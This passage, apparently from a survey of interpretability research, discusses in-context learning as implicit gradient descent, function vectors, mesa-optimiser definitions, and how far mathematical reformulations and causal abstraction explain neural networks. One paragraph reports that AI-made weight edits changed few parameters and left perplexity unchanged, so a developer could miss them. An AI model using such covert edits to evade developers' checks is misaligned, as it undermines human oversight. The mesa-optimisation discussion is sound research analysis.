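The second line uses only aᵀa = ‖a‖². The proof does not depend on training, so the identity holds for any nonzero a, even with random weights and a nonsense prompt.

The change also depends on the question token, through both a and δ. Suppose W is the row (2, 4), and the examples shift every attention output by δ = (0, 1). For a token with a = (1, 0), W must become (6, 4), which gives 6, the same as W(1, 1). This matrix gives 4 for a second token with a = (0, 1), the same output as without the examples, but the correct output is 8. The second token requires a different matrix, (2, 8). In this example, adding δ to every attention output would have worked for both tokens.

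In a real transformer, the residual connection also carries δ past the feed-forward layer, so Dherin and colleagues add a second correction equal to δ. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every position in the text, with a separate rank-one change for each. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) covers designs such as Llama and Gemma, and notes that the changes must be recomputed for each token.

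Dherin and colleagues show that, as a prompt grows token by token, the successive changes to W have the form of gradient descent. They concede that this follows from algebra, since any sequence of additions to a matrix is gradient descent on some suitably chosen loss. For evidence beyond the algebra, they trained a transformer on linear regression and compared the implied changes with those from ordinary fine-tuning. The two sets of changes reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. This supports a link to learning, but only in the kind of small model where such a link already existed.

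They also replaced attention with a recurrent layer and found that the implied changes kept fluctuating, whereas with attention they shrank as the prompt grew. They take this as a reason recurrent networks learn less well from prompts. But adding one more item to an average of n items changes it by only about 1/n, so averaging alone might explain why the changes shrink.

On its own, the identity explains little about in-context learning, because δ contains everything the model learned from the examples, and finding δ requires running the prompt through the attention layer. However, the identity makes it less surprising that ROME, the method for editing single facts, can force a chosen answer with a rank-one change, since such a change can send any one vector to any output.

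### Turning prompts into lasting edits

The identity becomes more useful if one change can serve many tokens. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, record aᵢ and δᵢ for a number of inputs and look for the single correction that fits them best. The best fixed vector is the average of the δᵢ. This gives a reason for an existing practice called activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding an average difference between two sets of activations. The best fixed matrix is

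Δ = (Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

which has the same least-squares form as the mesa-layer. They applied both corrections to all layers of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and then left out the prompt:

| Task | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Capitals of countries | 79.0% | 47.6% |
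| Looking up 32 invented facts | 100% | 91% |

The edit also worked about as well as a prompt at making the model rewrite toxic comments politely, though its rewrites kept somewhat less of the original meaning. For the invented facts, accuracy fell significantly when the question was worded differently from the one used to compute the edit. The result for capitals is harder to explain, since the model presumably knows them already.

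Skianis and Likas gave frontier models, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 16 examples of a task and access to the weights of a language model with 494 million parameters. The frontier models could edit the weights in any way that didn't require computing gradients. Averaged over all runs, including unfinished ones, the four editors scored between 80.5% and 92.6% without examples in the prompt. A scripted rank-one edit based on Dherin and colleagues' identity scored 12.8%, but Skianis and Likas tuned only its layer and size.

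In 89 of the 138 annotated runs, the editor mainly measured the average shift that the examples cause at the last prompt token and wrote that shift into the weights. Many of these edits work only when the prompt has the expected format. With a question-and-answer wording, the accuracy of Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, while prompting still reached 89%. Typical edits by Fable 5.1 changed about 8,500 parameters and left perplexity unchanged, so a developer who tested only general language ability would be unlikely to notice them.

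The same experiment shows why similarity scores are weak evidence about mechanism. The edited models gave the same output as the prompted model on 83% to 85% of test questions, and the fine-tuned models did so on 81% to 83%. Similarity measures taken inside the network didn't distinguish the two groups either. Methods that solve a task well end up with similar outputs and activations, whether or not they use gradients.

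### Inferring the task

Xie and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggest that a model uses the examples to infer which task the prompt is about. In training, it has met many kinds of text, each with its own hidden pattern. Given a prompt, it weighs the possible patterns:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, question) · p(task | examples)

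The sum runs over possible tasks. Suppose the right task starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, and each example is four times as likely under this task as under the alternatives. The task's probability is then under 2% after two examples, about 50% after five, and over 98% after eight. Performance should therefore stay flat and then rise steeply.

Bigelow and colleagues (2025) extend this account to activation steering in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They propose that examples in the prompt supply evidence, while steering changes the starting odds. In the example, steering that multiplies the odds by 64 should have the same effect as adding three more examples to the prompt. They report that a formula of this kind predicts language models' behaviour well, including sudden shifts when examples and steering are combined.

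The Bayesian and fine-tuning accounts differ on what wrong labels should do. A model fine-tuned on randomly labelled examples should learn nothing useful about how inputs relate to labels. On the Bayesian account, the examples mainly identify a familiar task, so the inputs and format may be enough. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that random labels often reduced accuracy only modestly, which favours the Bayesian account. Wei and colleagues later found that larger models begin to learn from deliberately switched labels, so in-context learning must involve more than recognising a familiar task.

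The sensitivity to example order that Shen and colleagues measured is a problem for both accounts. It counts against the simplest Bayesian model because Bayesian inference gives the same result in any order when the examples are independent.

Other results fit both accounts equally well. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions, then switched from one to the other mid-prompt. The more linear examples came first, the worse the model predicted the quadratic function. Evidence for the wrong task would have this effect, but so would gradient descent on all the examples together. Both accounts can also be true, since ridge regression, which described some of Akyürek and colleagues' trained models, is the Bayesian answer for noisy linear problems.

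### Function vectors

If a model infers a task, it must store the result somewhere. Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for this stored result by shuffling the labels in prompts and then restoring the normal output of one attention head at a time. A small number of heads brought back much of the probability of the right answer. The sum of these heads' average outputs is called a function vector, and inserting it into the model can make the model perform the task on a question with no examples.

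*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads by removing each kind from 12 language models. Rød and colleagues summarise the result as showing that few-shot learning in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads. Many of these heads start out as induction heads earlier in training. This doesn't contradict Olsson and colleagues' findings in small models, partly because those findings concern how much better a model predicts text later in a document, not how well it performs a task from examples.

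If one vector encodes the whole task, adding the same vector should work for every question. Skianis and Likas tested this with a script that wrote a constant vector into their small model. With the vector, the model scored 85% to 90% on antonyms, capitals and past tenses, and 48% on French translation. It scored less than 1% on doubling a number or adding seven to it, while prompting scored above 80% on both. A better choice of vector might have helped, as the script adjusted only the vector's layer and strength. Still, a constant vector seems to work best when it only has to select which stored association the model looks up.

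### Nearest neighbours and policy gradients

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared three language models with two simple classifiers. For each test question, they gave the models and the classifiers the same examples, which were the ones most similar to the question. One classifier was logistic regression, which learns by gradient descent, and the other was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote of the examples. The language models agreed slightly more often with the nearest-neighbour classifier.

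This difference is weak evidence about what happens inside the models. On news topics with ten examples, all five systems scored 88% or 89%, so their predictions could hardly differ much. On film reviews, the language models scored 90% to 93%, while the classifiers scored 72% and 73%. Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that language models rely on prior knowledge when the examples are not very relevant. They also caution that a more complex classifier trained by gradient descent might have matched the language models more closely.

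Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend the gradient analogy to prompts that show a model its own earlier attempts with scores. They construct attention weights that favour high-scoring attempts, much as a basic reinforcement learning method does. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions, so using it as evidence about trained language models raises the same difficulties as the original claim.

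### What would count as a mesa-optimiser

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is an optimiser in this sense. A mismatch between its objective and the one used in training may go unnoticed until the model encounters a new situation.

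A regression step inside a forward pass does not meet this definition. A single linear layer computes a weighted sum of labels. The squared error appears in the derivation, but the layer never calculates it or uses it to compare candidate answers. Deeper models come closer because they reduce an error over several steps, but they adjust only the coefficients of a formula to predict the next label, the task they were trained on. They don't choose actions, and they start over with each prompt.

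Von Oswald and colleagues nevertheless call their sequence models mesa-optimisers. The weaker definition behind this, which Narnoli and Surdeanu quote, covers any way of learning that a model acquires in training rather than from its design. By this definition the models are a first example, because nobody programmed the inner procedure and researchers could partly reconstruct its objective from the weights. The copying layer also adds false pairs to the inner regression problem, which is a harmless example of an inner objective that differs from the outer one.

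Sceptics answer that the regression models don't tell us much about language models. Shen and colleagues point out that the regression models were trained directly on the kind of problem they later solved in their prompts, so the ability did not emerge from ordinary text. Also, if we count any attention layer as an optimiser because we can rewrite it as a weight update, then networks with random weights, such as Deutch and colleagues' untrained models, count too, and being an optimiser is no longer a reason to worry. The regression models do show that training can produce a learning algorithm, but they give no sign that it produces goals.

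To show the worrying kind of optimisation, researchers would need to find a part of a language model that scores several possible answers or plans, and show that altering the scores changes the model's choice. Altering the represented objective should redirect behaviour on many unrelated tasks while leaving the model's knowledge and skills intact. The objective would also have to persist across prompts, and the model would have to pursue it competently in new situations, even where it conflicts with what training rewarded. Finding a gradient-like update in an attention layer would not establish any of these properties.

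The gradient-descent view fails the prediction test as an account of language models, because untrained networks matched its best-known evidence. The rank-one identity on its own is just a relabelling, and the edits derived from it only partly pass the intervention test because they can fail when the wording changes. Neither the gradient-descent view nor the identity has given safety teams a new way to look for mesa-optimisers.

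## When a reformulation adds understanding and when it does not

The rank-one prompt identity is exact but explains little. Path expansion is also only algebra, but it led researchers to the induction head. Philosophers have used the many cases of equivalent theories in physics to work out what a second formulation can add. Debate in the philosophy of neuroscience has been more about when a correct formula explains nothing. Recent experiments give reason to worry about this in neural networks too, since thousands of incompatible explanations can fit a single small network.

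### Two ways to solve a pendulum

Hunt (2020), in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, argues that two formulations can contain the same explanation of an event and still give us different understandings of it. This happens when reformulating changes what we need to know, or what is enough to know, to reach the answer. Writing "V" for "5" everywhere changes neither, so Hunt counts it as a trivial variant.

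A simple pendulum shows the difference. A ball of mass m hangs on a string of length l, at an angle θ from the vertical. In Newton's method, we list the forces, which are gravity and the unknown pull T of the string:

m ẍ = −T sin θ,  m ÿ = T cos θ − mg

Each dot stands for a rate of change over time. Substituting x = l sin θ and y = −l cos θ, multiplying the first equation by cos θ and the second by sin θ, and adding them removes T:

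l θ̈ = −g sin θ

In Lagrange's method, we write the kinetic energy minus the potential energy in terms of the one quantity that can vary, the angle:

L = ½ m l² θ̇² + m g l cos θ

The general rule d/dt(∂L/∂θ̇) = ∂L/∂θ then gives the same equation of motion. We never need to know that the string pulls on the ball. But if we want to know whether the string will break, we need the tension T, and Newton's equations give it directly.

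Hunt's example compares Lagrange's method with Hamilton's, which uses momentum instead of velocity. If the pendulum can swing in any direction, its momentum around the vertical stays constant, but its speed of rotation does not. The speed therefore remains a variable in Lagrange's formula. In Hamilton's, we can replace the momentum with a fixed number, which leaves one fewer variable to solve for.

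Richard Feynman gave another reason to keep several formulations. In his 1965 Nobel lecture, he said that theories with identical predictions can still suggest different ideas to someone looking for the next theory. He developed his own version of quantum mechanics from the Lagrangian.

Path expansion meets Hunt's condition because it shows that we need to know only the product of the query and key matrices, not the separate factors. The outer-product memory is more like Feynman's case. Once researchers saw linear attention as a memory, it was natural to ask how to overwrite an old entry, which led to the delta rule. Calling tokens "nodes" doesn't reduce what we need to know, though it may have prompted useful questions about bottlenecks.

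Hunt assumes that we already have a correct explanation to reorganise. This is true in the physics case, where Newton's laws explain the pendulum. But a list of a neural network's weights explains very little, so rearranging it may not be enough.

### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a mathematical model merely redescribes a phenomenon unless its parts plausibly correspond to parts of the mechanism behind it. One of their examples is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of finger movements. People who wag their index fingers in alternation involuntarily switch to moving them in step as they speed up. The model predicts this switch with an equation for the fingers' relative timing, but nothing in the equation stands for a nerve or a muscle.

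Philosophers also distinguish between how a system could work and how it actually works. A construction shows only how it could work. For example, the model that Fu and colleagues trained could not have been following the construction they gave for Newton's method.

Not everyone accepts the mapping requirement. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, points to computations that recur across the brain in different biological machinery. The details of any one circuit then explain little, and a better explanation may be that the computation encodes information efficiently. Some results on in-context learning offer a similar kind of explanation. Ahn and colleagues proved that a single linear attention layer can do no better than a preconditioned gradient step, which helps explain why training produces a layer that performs such a step, even before anyone inspects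 the weights. Because this kind of explanation depends on the task and the architecture, it is still more informative than an equivalence that holds for every network.

### Every ReLU network is a decision tree

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) proves an equivalence of that very general kind. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit replaces negative numbers with zero, so it is either on or off. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear formula. A decision tree can check the units one by one and store the right formula in the leaf at the end of each branch.

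Take a network with inputs a and b, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b),  h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

With the output h₁ − 2h₂, this network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 if both or neither are. With the output h₂ alone, it computes AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are. The tree first checks whether a + b is above 0, then whether it is above 1. This gives four leaves, but one is impossible, since no number is above 1 and not above 0. The other three are as follows:

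| Sum of the inputs | Formula for XOR | Formula for AND |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0 | 0 |
| above 0, up to 1 | a + b | 0 |
| above 1 | 2 − a − b | a + b − 1 |

Each additional unit doubles the number of leaves. Ten units give 1,024 leaves, and 64 give about 18 billion billion. A single feed-forward layer of the original transformer, with its 2,048 hidden units, gives more than 10⁶¹⁶. Removing impossible leaves helps a lot when there are few inputs. With two inputs, for example, a single layer of 64 units has at most 2,081 possible leaves. But the transformer layer has 512 inputs, and more than 10⁴⁹⁰ leaves can remain.

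The XOR and AND networks also show why a statement about all networks can't explain what one of them learned. Aytekin's theorem applies to both, so it can't account for the difference between them. That difference is in the formulas at the leaves, which we can find only by working through each network's weights. A general theorem can still provide a method for studying individual networks, as path expansion does, but the method has to produce a result that people can read.

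Aytekin's method of rewriting a network as a decision tree adds understanding for very small networks. One network was trained to compute x² for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5, and its tree shrank from 16 leaves to 5. The remaining leaves show that the network missed the symmetry of x² and that it continues in a straight line outside the training range. At x = 5, its formula gives 14.5 instead of 25. However, because the network has only one input, a plot would have revealed the same errors. The tree needed fewer multiplications and additions than the network, but slightly more memory.

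Defenders have had more success using the equivalence in the other direction. Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, represent a decision tree with 2ᴹ leaves using M neurons, so that trees can be trained with neural network methods. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) aims for a tree that covers a given set of a network's decisions. Such a tree needs at most one path per decision, but it doesn't describe what the network would do on other inputs. Judged by the four tests, the equivalence has so far given us a tool only for networks small enough to understand in other ways.

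### Every trained network is roughly a kernel machine

A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with stored training examples and adding up their contributions. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, shows that trained networks can be written in a similar form. Let y(x) be the network's output for an input x, and let ∇y(x) list how this output would change with each weight. If training takes infinitely small steps, the chain rule gives

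dy(x)/dt = −Σ L′ᵢ ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ)

where L′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for training example i. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

y(x) = y₀(x) + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here y₀ is the untrained network, and K is the dot product ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ) summed over training. The coefficient aᵢ is the average of −L′ᵢ, weighted by the same dot products.

The coefficients in this formula generally depend on the new input x, as Domingos acknowledges, whereas an ordinary kernel machine has a fixed coefficient for each training example. A linear model is an exception. Its gradients stay the same throughout training, so the formula reduces to Irie and colleagues' dual form. In a deep network, the gradients change as the network learns, so the formula is least like a kernel machine for the models that most need explaining.

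If the coefficients could depend on x in any way, the form would not restrict the function wherever K(x, x₁) is not zero, because we could represent any function there with a single training example by setting a₁(x) = (y(x) − y₀(x))/K(x, x₁). Domingos's coefficients are not arbitrary in this way, since the training history determines them, but computing them requires the gradients from all of training.

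Domingos concludes that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, and doubts that deep learning discovers new representations. On this view, gradient descent only selects from features that the architecture fixes in advance. This claim is less convincing because the gradients also depend on weights learned from data.

The formula suggests a way to trace predictions back to training examples, but Pruthi and colleagues had already published such a method, TracIn, earlier in 2020. TracIn adds up products of gradients at saved points in training. Later work has focused on the theorem itself. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* addresses its reliance on infinitely small steps, and *Can neural networks extrapolate?* discusses what it implies about inputs unlike the training data. The equivalence has therefore mostly added a theoretical justification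 for TracIn.

### Causal abstraction

Trees and kernel machines can match a network's outputs, but this doesn't show that the network works through the same steps. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Their definition requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Changing the activations and then applying the map must give the same result as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

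One example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. If the pairs are A, A and B, C, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". Replacing the result for the first pair with one from a run in which the first pair did not match changes the algorithm's answer to "yes". If the network implements this algorithm, copying the corresponding activations from that run should change its answer to "yes" too. Researchers repeat such swaps many times and report how often the network gives the same answer as the algorithm, which they call interchange intervention accuracy.

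The result depends on which maps are allowed. In a network trained on this task, researchers found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. But the algorithm did fit after they rotated the activation space so that a variable could correspond to a direction across many neurons.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network is small enough to check every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network run on its own with everything else removed.

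Researchers found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for them in the activations. Both algorithms fitted, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange accuracy.

The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and activations rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone.

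Having many circuits is less of a problem if we only want explanations that let us predict and control a network, a position that Méloux and colleagues take seriously. Also, many of the circuits may describe only how part of the network could compute XOR if it worked alone. If a neuron matters in one circuit but not in another, removing it from the full network may help us choose between the two. Having many circuits is most worrying when researchers stop at the first one that reproduces the right outputs. Language models are too large for an exhaustive search, so nobody knows how many rival explanations a typical published circuit has.

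### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that causal abstraction becomes trivial if the map can be any reversible function. Almost any network then implements almost any algorithm for its task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
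- Some setting of each layer's activations leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the order of the network's layers.
- The network gives the right answers.

Under the second and third assumptions, the map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Since the activations still identify the input, the map can calculate any of the algorithm's variables from them. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires.

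Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible maps to see whether this happens in practice. On the task with two pairs, a map reached over 80% interchange accuracy for a network with random weights. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm fitted randomly initialised models perfectly. It also fitted, though less well, the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which had not learned the task.

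The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They argued that, under loose definitions of computation, almost any object runs almost any program. Searle's example was a wall that runs a word processor. A common reply was that an object runs a program only if its causes and effects match the program's. The results of Sutter and colleagues suggest that this condition is not enough unless we also restrict the map between the object's states and the program's.

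### Reading one component at a time

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, found a related problem with explanations based on one attention pattern or weight matrix. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets. Each closing bracket has to match the last bracket that is still open, such as "]" for "[", so one would expect a model to attend to that open bracket.

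A model can also provably solve the task by attending equally to every token. Suppose the first layer represents each bracket by its type and depth, and each closing bracket's value is the negative of that of its matching opening bracket. In the average over "[()", the round brackets cancel and only "[" remains. The feed-forward layer can then determine which bracket should close next, even though the attention pattern doesn't reflect the structure of the text.

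Training produced a similar variety. The models were at least 97% accurate, but most did not attend to the last open bracket. On one test sequence, the attention patterns of models trained from 40 random starting points differed by 2.20 on average, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Fixing the first layer reduced the difference to 0.24, so restricting the architecture can make solutions much more alike.

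Wen and colleagues also show that two transformers can share an identical weight matrix and still compute different functions. They prove this by deleting weights from a much larger random transformer, so the result doesn't show that training usually produces such pairs. It also doesn't apply to methods that study several components together, such as the analysis of induction heads.

Asking what all good solutions have in common was more useful. Under certain conditions, a model that works at every sequence length must make matched pairs of brackets cancel out. Adding a training penalty that encouraged this improved accuracy on sequences about 16 times as long as those in training.

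### Which restrictions restore content

The most direct remedy is to restrict which maps are allowed before looking at the network. The translation between Newton's and Lagrange's equations is fixed in advance, whereas Sutter and colleagues fitted a new map to each network and algorithm. When they allowed only rotations and similar linear maps, the fit to the largest Pythia model improved roughly as the model learned the task. A good fit under this restriction is therefore some evidence about what training has done.

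Testing the map on new material also helps. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training, which suggests that they had partly memorised the answers. Fitting the same map to a network with random weights is another useful check. This matters even for linear maps, since Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that interchange accuracy exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task.

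Researchers can also require evidence that removing the parts an explanation leaves out makes no difference. Choosing the simplest explanation is less reliable, and Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not narrow the candidates to one. Networks they trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, perhaps because those networks had less spare capacity. If so, models trained on many tasks may be less ambiguous than the toy networks, but nobody has shown this for language models.

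Restricting the map to linear functions limits what it can find, because networks may not store all information linearly. Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that record a symbol's position in a sequence by the size of a vector instead of its direction, which a linear map would miss. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no comparable case in a pretrained language model.
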